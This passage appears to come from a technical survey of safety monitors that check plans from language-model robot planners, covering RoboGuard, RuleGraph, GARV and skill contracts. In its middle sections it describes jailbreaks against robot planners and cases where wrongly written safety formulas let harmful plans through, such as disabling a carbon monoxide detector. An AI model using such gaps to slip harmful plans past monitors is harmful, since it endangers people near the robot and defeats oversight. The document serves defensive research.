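When the switch finds a violation, it can respond in three ways. It can *reject* the plan, so neither delivery takes place. It can *repair* the plan by searching for a similar one that never reaches the *violated* state. Adding clean(wheels) before step 6 would work. Delivering the growth medium first would also work, but it changes the order the technician asked for. The designer therefore has to decide which changes the software may make by itself. Finally, the switch can have the planner *replan*, which could produce a better solution or another mistake.

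### Replanning with the reason for a violation

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early switch of this kind for robots directed by language models. A person writes the rules in English, GPT-4 translates them into linear temporal logic (LTL), and an expert in the logic checks each formula. Software compiles the formulas into an automaton, which tests every action the planner proposes. If an action would break a rule, the system blocks it and a language model explains the violation to the planner. Yang and colleagues include the explanation because blocking an action does not alone change the planner's prompt, so the planner would be likely to propose something similar again.

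In one test, Spot, a four-legged robot, had to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. Once the book was placed, the planner declared the task finished. The monitor rejected this because the rules also required the robot to put the mail on the office table and visit the television. The planner then added those steps.

Yang and colleagues also ran 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. One set of rules covered only the order in which the robot entered rooms. The other also covered objects, with rules such as closing the fridge after opening it.

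| Method | Safe, room rules | Completed, room rules | Safe, object rules | Completed, object rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without the rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| Rules in the planner's prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Telling the planner the rules was much less effective than enforcing them. On the real robot, a planner with more than five rules in its prompt never stayed safe. Without the expert's check, translation errors lowered the Safety Chip's safety by 6 to 16 points and its task completion by 10 to 22 points.

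The two scores of 100% partly follow from how Yang and colleagues measured safety. A run counted as unsafe if it entered a state that the automaton marks as invalid, and the monitor was built to block those states. The simulator also supplied the objects' true positions and conditions. The scores therefore show that the enforcement works, but not that the rules cover every danger or that a real robot would recognise its surroundings correctly.

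Xu and colleagues object that approving one action at a time can lead a robot into a dead end. If the cleaning mat is out of service, for example, a step-by-step monitor would let the delivery robot enter the animal house, and the problem would appear only later, when the robot could no longer take the medium to the cell-culture room. SafePilot therefore checks complete plans. If a plan breaks a rule, SafePilot prompts the language model for a new plan from the beginning, specifying which step broke which rule. In 50 block-stacking problems, this specific feedback produced more valid plans than reporting only that the plan was invalid.

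SafePilot also keeps the human expert, who must approve each formula only once because the automaton can be reused for the same task and rules. SafePilot guarantees that any plan it releases satisfies the formulas, but not that it will find one. In the main block-stacking tests, it allowed 20 attempts at a plan. A robot that is already carrying something when the attempts run out still needs a fallback.

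### RoboGuard

Experts cannot review new formulas every time a robot discovers a room or someone moves a chair. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, therefore gave this work to a second language model. Their system, RoboGuard, starts with general rules in English, such as "do not harm humans", and a list of the functions that the robot can call. It then works in four stages:

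1. The robot's mapping software keeps a graph of regions and objects. Its links record which regions the robot can travel between and from which region it can reach each object.
2. The second model, which Ravichandran and colleagues call the *root of trust*, receives the graph and the general rules. It reasons in writing about how each rule applies to the current surroundings and produces a formula for it. RoboGuard joins the formulas into one, φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, which a plan satisfies only if it satisfies all of them.
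3. Software translates the planner's proposal into the same vocabulary, which consists of actions paired with places and objects on the map, such as goto(region 1). It compiles φ_safe into an automaton and runs the proposal through it.
4. If the automaton ends in a safe state, the robot receives the plan. Otherwise the algorithm returns φ_safe in its place.

The root-of-trust model writes the rules without receiving the user's instruction, so a malicious prompt may take control of the planner but does not reach this model. RoboGuard also works with any planner whose output it can translate, so it keeps some of the black-box character of the classical Simplex design.

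Ravichandran and colleagues describe the last stage as *control synthesis*, which should follow the user's wishes as far as the rules permit. But the algorithm returns a formula after a violation, and a formula made up of prohibitions does not specify what the robot should do. For example, a robot can satisfy "never enter corridor B" by standing still. The designer has to either add a component that turns φ_safe into a new plan or treat the violation as a stop and make sure that stopping is safe.

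They prove that the output of this stage complies with φ_safe, whatever the planner proposes. As they acknowledge, safety then depends on whether φ_safe matches what the designer considers safe.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot directed by a planner based on GPT-4o, in simulation and in the real world. They used an office building and an office park as settings, and varied the contents of both in simulation. They attacked the planner with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. Without protection, the robot carried out 92.3% of the unsafe plans. With RoboGuard, it carried out less than 2.5% of them and performed no worse on safe plans. They report that RoboGuard also held up against attacks adapted to it and benefited greatly from the root-of-trust model's written reasoning.

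### When the formula is wrong

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, October 2026) tested RoboGuard again, using 70 attacks based on RoboGuard's own benchmark and 97 longer instructions, most of which hide one harmful task among legitimate ones. Four harmful plans passed in the first set and nine in the second. Taheri and colleagues traced all 13 to formulas that the root-of-trust model had written wrongly and the automaton had then applied correctly.

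In one case, the instruction was to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. The root-of-trust model wrote G ¬switchoff(oven), which forbids the robot from turning the oven *off*. The automaton accepted the dangerous plan and would have rejected a plan that turned the oven off at the end.

In another case, the attacker wanted the robot to take a carbon monoxide detector off its outlet and put it on a closet shelf. The model wrote a safety rule that forbade switching the detector off but not removing it. The rule also required the detector to end up on the shelf, as the attacker wanted. This is surprising because RoboGuard is designed to keep the user's instruction away from that model.

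A similar slip would defeat the contamination rule. If a model exchanged the two rooms, it would write

G (culture → (¬animal W clean)).

This formula accepts the dangerous plan in the table, because the robot does not go back to the animal house after the cell-culture room. It rejects the safe alternative of delivering the medium first. Both formulas are valid LTL, and they look almost the same. A designer can catch this kind of mistake by running a few plans already known to be safe or unsafe through each new automaton. Omissions are harder to catch, because the designer has to think of the missing case, such as disabling a detector by moving it.

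The number of successful attacks also depended on the model and on what the attacker knew. With GPT-4o, four of the 70 attacks succeeded. Seven succeeded when Taheri and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Seven also succeeded with GPT-4o when the attacker could read the formulas and look for hazards they did not cover.

### Refusing only part of an instruction

Taheri and colleagues also criticise earlier defences for treating an instruction as a single unit. A technician may ask for ten harmless deliveries and one dangerous one. If the switch rejects the whole plan, the ten deliveries do not happen either. Their system, RuleGraph, tries to remove the dangerous part and complete the rest:

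1. A language model turns six general principles, such as keeping exits clear, into rules for the objects on the map. The rules are English sentences such as "never touch a person while holding a knife". The model writes them before the instruction arrives.
2. The system splits the instruction into parts and judges each one in the context of the whole. If parts that are harmless alone would together cause harm, it removes the smallest group that breaks the combination.
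3. It derives a goal from the remaining parts and checks that the resulting state of the world would be safe. Without a safe goal, it refuses the instruction.
4. For each relevant rule, it writes a separate plan to reach the goal. A simulator checks that the robot could carry out the plan, and a judging model checks it against that one rule. The judge never receives the planner's justification, so a persuasive argument cannot influence the verdict.
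5. It combines the plans in pairs and checks each result against both sets of rules, until one plan satisfies them all.

In one example, the robot is told to tidy a living room, switch on the television and balance an open bottle on top of it. RuleGraph drops the bottle task and keeps the other two. Three rules remain relevant, so it writes three plans. It merges two of them, then merges the result with the third.

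Taheri and colleagues compared RuleGraph with RoboGuard and two other defences. One of these writes a single plan and revises it after feedback from a judging model. The other, SafePlan, screens the instruction, writes conditions for the plan and then checks the plan against them. All four used GPT-4o. They counted an instruction as handled correctly if the robot completed all of its legitimate parts and none of its harmful ones, or refused it when it had no legitimate part.

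| Defence | Harmful plans, 70 attacks | Handled correctly, 70 attacks | Harmful plans, 97 compound instructions | Handled correctly, 97 compound instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan with a judge | 4.3% | 87.1% | 14.4% | 18.6% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 82.9% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 94.3% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 98.6% | 0% | 83.5% |

RuleGraph also completed all 40 harmless instructions in a separate test, so its zeros do not come from refusing everything. When Taheri and colleagues replaced the graph with one plan that had to satisfy all the rules at once, the system handled 67% of the compound instructions correctly and let two harmful plans through. Most of its advantage over the earlier defences therefore seems to come from splitting the instruction and deriving a safe goal, with a smaller contribution from the graph.

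The other defences scored low partly because they were designed to keep harmful plans from running, and the scoring counts even a safe refusal as a failure on most compound instructions. Taheri and colleagues also wrote the compound instructions themselves. Zero harmful plans in 97 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. RuleGraph has no equivalent of RoboGuard's theorem, because language models make all of its safety judgements. Several of its stages read the user's instruction, which gives an attacker more places to attack, but an attacker with access to the intermediate results failed in all 70 attempts.

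The extra checks also take time. If eight rules are relevant and each leads to a different plan, RuleGraph writes at least 15 plans and evaluates each one. The delivery robot could do that before it leaves the dock, but probably not between two decisions 5 seconds apart.

### What has to be trusted

The systems differ mainly in where they rely on human judgement and where they rely on a model's.

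| | Fixed rules | Rules written by a model | A model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people have to trust | the list of rules and its translation | the model's reading of each map | every verdict |
| What an expert can review in advance | the formulas, once | the formulas, after each change | the prompt and test results |
| A new object appears on the map | no rule until someone adds one | the model can write a rule | the model can judge it directly |
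| Typical failure | a missing rule | a wrong or incomplete formula | a missed danger or a false stop |

Fixed rules are the easiest to defend in a safety review, because an expert can read them and the automaton applies them the same way every time. They suit a laboratory with a stable map and a known list of chemicals better than a robot that keeps encountering unfamiliar objects.

DESPITE provides some evidence of how much checking model-written rules need. A language model wrote the danger conditions for DESPITE's tasks, and automated checks removed those that did not work. Human reviewers then rejected 32.6% of the remaining 18,219 tasks. This shows that automated checks miss many problems, though it is not an error rate for the conditions, because some tasks were rejected for implausible settings instead.

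A model can judge plans without formulas, but some models do this much better than others. Altaweel and colleagues had six models judge complete household plans. Grok-3-mini detected 95.5% of the harmful plans and GPT-4o-mini 94%, while Mixtral-8x22B detected 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. Judging each step separately, with an updated record of the surroundings, helped the weaker models, but with Grok-3-mini the share of alarms that were correct fell from 92.9% to 68.9%. When judging single steps, models raised alarms over harmless ones such as approaching a rubbish bin.

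False alarms would make up a larger share of alarms in normal use, where harmful plans are rare. Consider a judge that detects 95% of harmful plans and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful, the judge raises about 50 false alarms for each harmful plan it catches. Staff who review these alarms may start approving plans without reading them.

A model that writes or judges rules may also share the planner's blind spots. In Zhang and colleagues' study, breaches of privacy and social norms made up 18.4% of the tasks that were easiest for models to complete safely and 40% of the hardest. If a planner doesn't flag entering a consultation as inappropriate, a similar model may not write a rule against it. People should therefore write rules about privacy and social norms themselves where they can.

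As with the barriers at the motors, a designer can let a language model add rules without letting it loosen the fixed ones. Every plan must then satisfy

φ_fixed ∧ φ_model,

where experts write the first formula and the model writes the second. In the oven example, a fixed rule might say that a robot that switches an oven on must later switch it off. Combined with the model's mistaken rule against switching it off, this would block any plan that turned the oven on, so the dangerous plan would fail.

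The mistaken rule could still do harm, because it would also stop the robot from turning off an oven that someone else had left on. To prevent this, the designer can keep a short list of protective steps, such as switching off an appliance, that no model-written rule may forbid.

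## Harms a switch at the plan cannot see

Suppose the planner repairs the contamination plan by adding clean(wheels) just before the robot enters the cell-culture room. The automaton accepts the new plan. But the navigation skill chooses the route for the third step, goto(bench 2), and the shortest way from the animal house to bench 2 may lead through the cell-culture room. If it does, the robot carries contamination into that room three steps before it cleans its wheels. The automaton applied a correct rule correctly, but it could not detect the violation because the plan lists only the destination of each trip.

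### Some refinement or every refinement

A *refinement* is one concrete way of carrying out a symbolic step. The step goto(bench 2) has a refinement for every combination of route and speed that the navigation skill might use. R(π) is the set of executions that the robot might produce from a plan π. A monitor's approval of π is sound only if every execution in R(π) is safe, because the monitor does not control which one happens. If only some are safe, the robot could carry out the plan without harm, but it might not.

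All the executions in R(π) leave the same record at the plan layer, π, so a switch there cannot distinguish harmful executions from harmless ones. The set grows quickly. If the navigation skill can choose among four routes for each of the plan's three goto steps, the plan allows 64 journeys, and a single harmful one makes the approval unsound.

#### What planning research guarantees

Researchers in automated planning have mostly needed the weaker condition. Many planners first find an abstract plan that ignores some details, such as whether a door is locked, and then add steps until the plan works in full detail. In *The Downward Refinement Property*, Bacchus and Yang (1991) say that a hierarchy of planning levels has the *downward refinement property* if, whenever a concrete solution exists, the planner can refine every abstract plan into one without switching to a different abstract plan.

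*Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, a longer paper by Bacchus and Yang, calls this a strong requirement that is not often met in practice. It therefore models planning where an abstract plan has a workable refinement only with some probability p, and the planner has to back up and try again when refinement fails. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011), which describes a well-known planner, also says that the property can rarely be guaranteed in real planning problems.

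Even where the property holds, it guarantees only that some refinement reaches the goal. Software that plans tasks and motions together has the same aim. The algorithm in *An Anytime Hierarchical Approach for Stochastic Task and Motion Planning* (2021) searches for a high-level policy in which each action has a valid low-level refinement. A designer could count a refinement as valid only if it is also safe, and the search would then produce a safe execution. That would protect people only if the robot followed that execution rather than another in R(π).

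#### What supervisory control requires

Supervisory control theory comes closer to what a safety reviewer needs. In 1990 Zhong and Wonham studied machines with two levels of control. Events happen at the low level, and a channel reports some of them to a high-level supervisor. That supervisor decides which reported events to forbid, and a low-level supervisor has to turn the decision into something the machine can do.

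Da Cunha and Cury's *Hierarchically Consistent Controlled Discrete Event Systems* formally defines *hierarchical consistency*. The two levels are consistent if, for every behaviour that a high-level supervisor could enforce in its simplified model, some low-level supervisor can make the real machine produce exactly that behaviour, as far as the reports show.

*Command and Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Ngo and Seow, 2013) gives one condition that helps to secure this. The high level may treat a reported event as preventable only if every sequence leading to it from the previous report contains something that the low level can disable. Suppose the delivery robot reports "entered the corridor". If the drive controller can always hold the robot at the door, the event is preventable. If someone can also push the robot through the door with its motors off, the controller cannot prevent that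 way of entering, and the designer has to split the report into two events, "drove in" and "was pushed in". Da Cunha and Cury point out that earlier methods restored consistency by adding events like this, which makes the model larger.

Consistency also shows only that a suitable low-level supervisor exists, and someone still has to build it. On many robots with a language-model planner, the plan layer's prohibitions are not passed beyond the monitor, so a navigation skill that always takes the shortest route has no information about them.

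### GARV

*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, October 2026) presents a checker for violations that the plan doesn't show. In its main example, a robot must never enter a construction area, a rule written as G ¬goto(construction area). The planner writes a single step, goto(laboratory), and a monitor that reads only this step accepts it. But the route on the map runs through the construction area, so the robot's actual sequence is goto(construction area), goto(laboratory), which breaks the rule. GARV writes out this full sequence before it applies the rule.

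#### The action contract and the search

GARV needs a plan, a monitor for the safety rule, an *action contract*, and a map in the form of a graph, whose nodes are regions and whose links are the moves the robot can make between them. For each step and starting location, the contract lists every movement and event on the map that the step might cause. For goto(laboratory), it could contain only the route the navigation software always picks, all the shortest routes, or every route up to a certain length. For inspect(sensor), it includes the drive to the sensor if the documentation says inspecting involves driving there. If a movement is unknown, GARV leaves the case unresolved rather than treating it as safe, unless the contract assumes the worst case.

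The search works on triples (v, q, i), where v is the robot's location, q is the state of the monitor's automaton and i is the step in progress. From each triple, GARV follows every move that the contract allows and updates all three entries. There are four possible outcomes:

- If the plan can finish and no move leads to a violation, GARV certifies the plan.
- If some move leads to a violation, GARV records the route as a counterexample.
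- If a violation exists but the navigation software accepts a prescribed route, GARV looks for the cheapest safe route that keeps the plan's destinations.
- If the robot cannot finish the plan at all under the contract, GARV reports that it is infeasible.

There are at most |V| × |Q| × (m + 1) triples for |V| regions, |Q| automaton states and m steps. A laboratory with 20 regions, the three-state contamination automaton and a seven-step plan gives at most 480 triples. GARV never has to list the complete journeys, and there may be far more of those.

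#### The theorem and its conditions

Das and colleagues prove three statements:

1. If GARV certifies a plan, every execution that the contract represents satisfies the rule. This assumes that the contract includes every sequence of map-level events that the robot's software can produce, and that the monitor recognises violations exactly.
2. If the contract is also exact, so that it contains nothing the software cannot do, GARV finds a counterexample whenever a violating execution exists, and only then.
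3. If the robot can be held to a chosen route, any safe route that GARV returns satisfies the rule and costs no more than any other safe route with the same destinations.

The proof proceeds move by move along a route. The search includes every move in the contract and passes the same event to the monitor, so any violation on the route also appears in the search.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet. According to Das and colleagues, any of these faults can invalidate a certificate: a missing link on the map, an outdated map, an undocumented effect of a command, or a mismatch between the contract and the real routing policy.

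#### What the tests found

Das and colleagues compared the monitor's verdict on each plan with its verdict on the written-out sequence. They wrote 28 plans by hand. In another 14 cases, the plans came from SPINE, a language-model planner that works from a map of regions. The rules for those cases came from RoboGuard, which uses a second model to write the safety formulas.

| Plans | Cases | Hazard hidden by the plan | Hazard visible in the plan | Safe plan accepted | Interface error |
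|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 28 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| SPINE with RoboGuard | 14 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

In all 12 hand-written cases with a hidden hazard, the monitor accepted the plan and rejected the written-out sequence. It also judged the 16 controls correctly, accepting 14 safe plans and rejecting two that named the forbidden area. Das and colleagues designed the 12 cases to contain this gap, so the result shows that expanding the plan works but not how often such hazards occur.

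The cases with SPINE are more informative. RoboGuard wrongly judged two plans safe, both of which named the laboratory but not the construction area on the way. These were not the translation errors that Taheri and colleagues found, because RoboGuard's model wrote the intended prohibition for all four maps. In two other cases, SPINE listed the construction area as a separate step, and RoboGuard blocked the plan. RoboGuard's protection therefore depended on how much of the route the planner wrote down. Each case ran only once, and 14 cases are too few to estimate a rate.

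All five interface errors came from inspect steps. SPINE attached an object and a question to each step, while the monitor's interface was built to take a single value. The monitor returned no verdict, so the errors count as neither safe nor unsafe. A designer who connects a planner to a separately built monitor should expect such mismatches and make the robot refuse any step the monitor cannot read.

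Das and colleagues also report testing the options for checking several routes and for finding a safe one. On 40 small maps, GARV agreed with an exhaustive listing of routes in all 160 comparisons. On 30 larger maps with a hazard on the shortest route, it found a safe route in 72 of 90 evaluations and found none within the permitted length in the other 18. These reports conflict with the paper's discussion, where they still describe both options as awaiting evaluation.

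For a fixed forbidden region, a much simpler method did as well as GARV in all 90 evaluations. It deletes the region from the map and finds the shortest remaining route. GARV is more useful when the robot may take any of several routes, or when a rule depends on where the robot has already been, as the contamination rule does.

None of these experiments used a robot. The maps did not change, and the written-out sequences came from a routing policy rather than from measured movements.

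### Harms that a safe route leaves open

A certified route lists the regions the robot will pass through but leaves out much of what can go wrong inside them. The central gap in checking plans, according to the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), is that a plan can meet its specification while the robot carrying it out is still unsafe. Four further causes of harm matter for the delivery robot.

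#### Speed, force and timing

The step place(bottle, shelf) does not specify a speed. If the arm lowers the bottle at 5 centimetres per second, the bottle lands gently. At 50 centimetres per second, it has 100 times as much kinetic energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, and the glass may break. The plan is the same in both cases. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) separates semantic safety from the safety of physical contact. A sensible plan can still lead to dangerous contact, while a low-level controller that limits force can make an awkward plan harmless.

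Tests with recent language models suggest that the distinction matters in practice. *LEASH* (2026) evaluates a safeguard for robots directed by such models. It reports that, with the safeguard on, the harm rate was 12.68% for GPT-6 Luna in simulation and 38.46% for Grok 4.7 on a physical robot. Both models often failed to follow instructions, but part of the harm came from unstable motion, which better judgement about the plan would not have prevented.

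Counting a plan's steps is also a poor way to measure time. One instruction in *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark for robots directed by language models, requires the robot to pour oil into a pan no more than two steps after switching on the stove. A monitor can count the steps, and two steps take 10 seconds if each takes 5. But if the robot has to wait three minutes for someone to move out of its way, the count is still two and the empty pan is dangerously hot.

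#### A world that changes after the approval

*SafeMind* also contains 750 pairs in which the instruction stays the same and the scene differs. "Turn on the microwave" is harmless in one picture, but in the other a cat is lying inside. The benchmark tests whether a planner notices the cat. But a switch at the plan cannot detect a cat that climbs in after the monitor has approved the step.

The risk depends on how long an approval must last. Suppose the approval of a 5-minute plan relies on ten facts, such as an open door or a clear bench, and each changes at random about once an hour. The chance that all ten stay the same for 5 minutes is e^(−10 × 5/60), or about 43%. Most changes will be harmless, but the approval has no basis once a relevant fact has changed. If the monitor rechecks the facts before every 5-second step, the chance of a change during a step falls to about 1.4%. Rechecking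 helps a great deal with doors and benches, but little with a person walking toward the robot, who can cover 8 metres in those 5 seconds.

#### A skill that fails or half succeeds

A symbolic plan records the intended effect of each step. Once clean(wheels) has run, the contamination automaton moves to its *clean* state, even if the cleaning mat was dry. The monitor then lets the robot into the cell-culture room and bases every later verdict on the same error.

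A skill can meet its formal goal and still leave a hazard behind. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks for robot arms, gives the example of an orange that the arm releases too high above a plate. The task counts as complete because the orange is briefly on the plate, but the orange then bounces off. A bottle on a shelf may also count as delivered when it stands too close to the edge. To catch such cases, the simulation runs for another five seconds after the robot has finished.

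Failed attempts are also more dangerous. In *SafeManip* (2026), another benchmark for robot arms, situations that called for care led to violations roughly 1.7 to 7 times more often in failed episodes than in successful ones. So the robot is more likely to do harm when a skill is failing, which is also when the plan least accurately describes what is happening.

#### Symbols attached to the wrong thing

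Suppose the step `pick(sample 12)` is correct, but the vision software has put the label "sample 12" on the neighbouring tube. The monitor checks the label against the order and approves the step. As with the bottle of acid recorded as water, a switch at the actuators would not help without another source of information, such as a barcode reader in the gripper.

The monitor's object list can also label the objects correctly but omit a relation between them. In one of Luo and colleagues' tasks, a robot must move a coffee can onto a plate, but the can is holding up a bottle. If the robot simply moves the can, the bottle falls, yet an ordinary test counts the task as a success. If the list includes both objects but does not record that the can supports the bottle, the monitor cannot apply any rule about support.

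Developers of plan checkers acknowledge these limits. *SafeInferCom* (2026) uses a formal verifier to guide a language model as it writes a plan. Its guarantee is relative to the task description it receives, and explicitly excludes errors in linking the task to the world, omissions from the symbolic model, and failures of perception or execution.

### How much harm occurs during execution

Measuring how much harm gets past a switch at the plan would require running plans that a monitor had approved and counting the resulting accidents. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done exactly this. *SLoSa* (2026), a study of small language models for robot planning, comes closest. It tested two planners in 30 trials each on stacking blocks with a desktop arm. A formal verifier accepted 17 plans from one planner and 19 from the other, and only those ran on the arm. The study has a separate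 category for approved plans that the arm could not complete because it placed blocks too imprecisely or the stack rose beyond its reach. The verifier had no information about precision or reach. But the study counted failures rather than harm, and failures in block stacking seldom hurt anyone.

Benchmarks for vision-language-action models offer rougher evidence about harm. These models turn camera images and an instruction directly into motion, so they fill the same role as a skill. The benchmark instructions are mostly for ordinary household tasks, so a monitor at the plan would probably not flag them.

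- *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checked simulated runs against safety rules. According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), models that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule.
- *SafeManip* found violations in 29–42% of all runs on the newer RoboCasa365. On LIBERO, a different set of tasks, the range was 3–27%.

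These figures suggest that current learned skills often carry out harmless instructions in unsafe ways. They do not show how often a robot with a switch at the plan would hurt someone, because the tests took place in simulation and counted broken rules, many of which would cause no injury. The results also depend on which rules the researchers chose. Rates differed widely between the two sets of tasks in *SafeManip*, so a designer cannot assume that a rate will hold for another robot or workplace.

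A low rate of violations can mislead too. Luo and colleagues point out that a robot may break few rules because it rarely acts, or because it fails before it reaches the dangerous part of the task. They therefore report separate rates for safe and unsafe success, which add up to the ordinary success rate. A designer who tests skills for the delivery robot should do the same.

### Whether more detailed plans would help

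More detailed plans would help with some causes of these gaps more than with others. The planner could write out every corridor, speed limit, grip force and expected result, and the monitor could check them all.

| Cause | What a more detailed plan could add | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden route | every region on the way | a guarantee that the robot follows the route |
| Speed, force and timing | numerical limits | a component that enforces the limits |
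| Change after the approval | a list of facts to check again | knowledge of the change |
| Failed or half-finished skill | a test and an alternative for each result | a sensor that can tell the results apart |
| Wrong object or missing relation | a fuller description of the scene | an independent source for the description |

#### The cost of checking

Listing regions takes very little time. On Das and colleagues' maps with 100 regions, allowing routes up to four moves longer than the shortest raised the median checking time from 0.355 to 1.989 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time to build the map and the contract, but a designer still has no good reason to leave the route out of the check.

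Tracking physical detail requires much more computation. With 100 regions, three automaton states and a seven-step plan, GARV examines at most 2,400 triples. If the monitor also distinguishes ten speeds, ten tilt angles and ten liquid levels in the container, the number rises to 2.4 million. If it also divides each region, say 5 metres square, into 10-centimetre squares, the number reaches 6 billion. A clever algorithm would not visit all of them, but adding detail soon removes the advantage of working with symbols.

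Checking that the two levels match is hard as well. In *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, Komenda and Masopust (2022) study machines whose sensors miss some events. A condition called observation consistency helps carry guarantees from the high level down to the low one in these machines. Roughly, if two high-level histories look the same to the sensors, the machine must have two detailed histories behind them that also look the same. Komenda and Masopust leave open whether any algorithm can test this condition for every model. The problem is PSPACE-hard, so even if such an algorithm exists, it is likely to be impractical for large models.

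Komenda and Masopust recommend stricter conditions that are easy to test. The designer can pass every event that the sensors detect up to the high level, or use only high-level events that the sensors can detect. The second option suits the delivery robot better, because reporting everything would give the plan layer too much detail. A rule about "clean wheels", for example, should wait until the robot can detect whether its wheels are clean.

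#### More false stops

A monitor that requires every permitted execution to be safe will also reject plans that the robot would have carried out safely. In one of Das and colleagues' cases, all the shortest routes were safe. When they also allowed routes one move longer, the permitted routes included an unsafe one and the plan lost its certificate, although the robot's usual route had not changed. They therefore warn against including routes that the navigation software could never choose.

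Control over the route helps more than detail does. In all 90 evaluations on larger maps, the permitted routes included an unsafe one, so a monitor that couldn't control the route would have had to reject every plan. A monitor that could control it could let 72 of the 90 go ahead.

Prescribing a route also takes away the skill's freedom to adapt. If someone parks a trolley in the corridor, the robot has to wait or ask for a new approval. A contract that allows detours lets the robot drive around the trolley, but then the monitor has to find every detour safe. The same trade-off applies to speed and force. If the plan fixes an exact grip force, the gripper cannot tighten when a wet bottle starts to slip, but a wide range may include forces that crack the glass.

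#### Dependence on the map

Someone has to keep each added detail correct. Suppose a technician unlocks a door that the map shows as a wall. The navigation skill detects the opening with its laser scanner and takes the shortcut, which leads past an open fume cupboard. GARV certified the longer route, and its proof is still valid for the map, but the robot is no longer following any route in the contract. The more freely a skill responds to live sensor data, the harder it is to write a contract that covers everything it may do.

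The designer could forbid the skill from using openings that are not on the map. This would restore the certificate, but something has to enforce the restriction while the robot moves, and the plan layer does not control individual movements.

Some of the missing information does not exist yet when the planner writes the plan, such as the position of a trolley that arrives three seconds later.

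## Building a switch at the skill boundary and around generated code

A monitor at the skill boundary can use information that did not exist when the planner wrote the plan. It reads each skill call before the skill starts and can keep checking until the skill ends, so it has the name of the step and live readings of the gripper, the beaker and the speed. But it also needs a statement of what the skill may do, to compare with those readings. GARV's action contracts listed the movements a step might cause, so that software could verify routes in advance. A contract used while the robot is working also needs conditions that a monitor can measure.

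### A contract for carrying an open beaker

*SkiNet, A Petri Net Generation Tool* (2022) presents software for verifying robots built from skills. It defines a skill partly by its preconditions, invariants and effects. Preconditions must hold before the skill starts, and invariants must hold while it runs. The effects depend on whether the skill succeeds, fails or stops early. For the delivery robot's skill carry_open(beaker, room 3), the designer should also list conditions for aborting. The numbers below and the rest of the example are invented.

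| Part of the contract | Condition | Who checks it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | the order names this beaker and room 3 | monitor at the plan | before it releases the step |
| Start | the beaker is upright and its liquid is at least 2 cm below the rim | monitor at the skill, with a camera on the gripper | just before the robot moves |
| Throughout | speed at most 0.4 m/s, speeding up or slowing at most 0.5 m/s² | monitor at the skill | on every target speed, 10 times a second |
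| Abort | the gripper tilts more than 10 degrees, its grip weakens, or 2 minutes pass without arrival | monitor at the skill | 10 times a second |
| Left behind after success | the robot is stationary in room 3, with the beaker upright and as full as before | monitor at the skill, with new images | when the skill reports that it has finished |
| Left behind after an abort | the robot is stationary, the gripper is closed and level, and the planner has a report of the fault | monitor at the skill | before any other skill may start |

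The 2 centimetres below the rim leave room for the liquid to rise when the robot brakes. When the robot speeds up or slows at rate a, the liquid climbs one side of the beaker by about r·a/g, where r is the beaker's radius and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. A sudden change can roughly double that height. With a radius of 4 centimetres and sudden full braking at 2 metres per second squared, the liquid climbs about 1.6 centimetres. The skill never brakes that hard, but the switch at the wheels may have to if someone steps out of a doorway, and a fuller beaker would then spill.

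The monitor can correct a breach of the speed limits without ending the trip. If the skill commands 0.6 metres per second, the monitor reduces the command to 0.4. The abort conditions cover faults that a lower speed would not fix. When one is met, the monitor takes control from the skill, stops the robot gently in 0.8 seconds and keeps the gripper closed and level.

The abort threshold also has to allow for the monitor's delay. This beaker spills at a tilt of about 27 degrees if the liquid is still. Suppose a joint fails and the gripper tips at 30 degrees per second. The monitor may need 0.2 seconds to respond, and the gripper tips another 6 degrees in that time. With a threshold of 10 degrees, the fallback would start to level the arm at 16 degrees, but with a threshold of 25 it would start at 31, after the spill.

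The skill should not run these checks itself, because one fault could then disable both the skill and its monitor. *Cross-layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems* (2024) describes a toolset that generates the monitoring code from the skill's formal definition and stops the skill if an invariant fails. The skill language in *PROSKILL* (2024) uses one model for checks before and during execution. Before the robot runs, software tests whether each basic skill can start, succeed and fail, and whether the robot can interrupt it. It also tests whether a skill made up of others can finish too early or too late. These tests can expose contradictory contracts, such as one that requires the arm to be folded at the start and extended throughout.

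#### Confirming the state left behind

A skill's report that it has finished is weak evidence that it worked. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a system for language-model agents that operate devices, therefore treats a device's acknowledgement only as a record that the call took place. Its contracts specify the evidence needed to confirm each effect. In the paper's heating example, the system needs three consecutive readings of 79–81°C, taken one second apart by a sensor separate from the heater.

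Sometimes a robot cannot find out whether an action happened. Suppose the delivery robot asks a pump to add 5 millilitres of acid to a flask, receives no reply, and has no sensor that can show whether the acid went in. It must either retry and risk adding 10 millilitres, or move on and risk leaving the flask without acid. Li and colleagues prove that no controller can then guarantee all three of the following: that it never wrongly reports success, never duplicates the action, and always finishes eventually.

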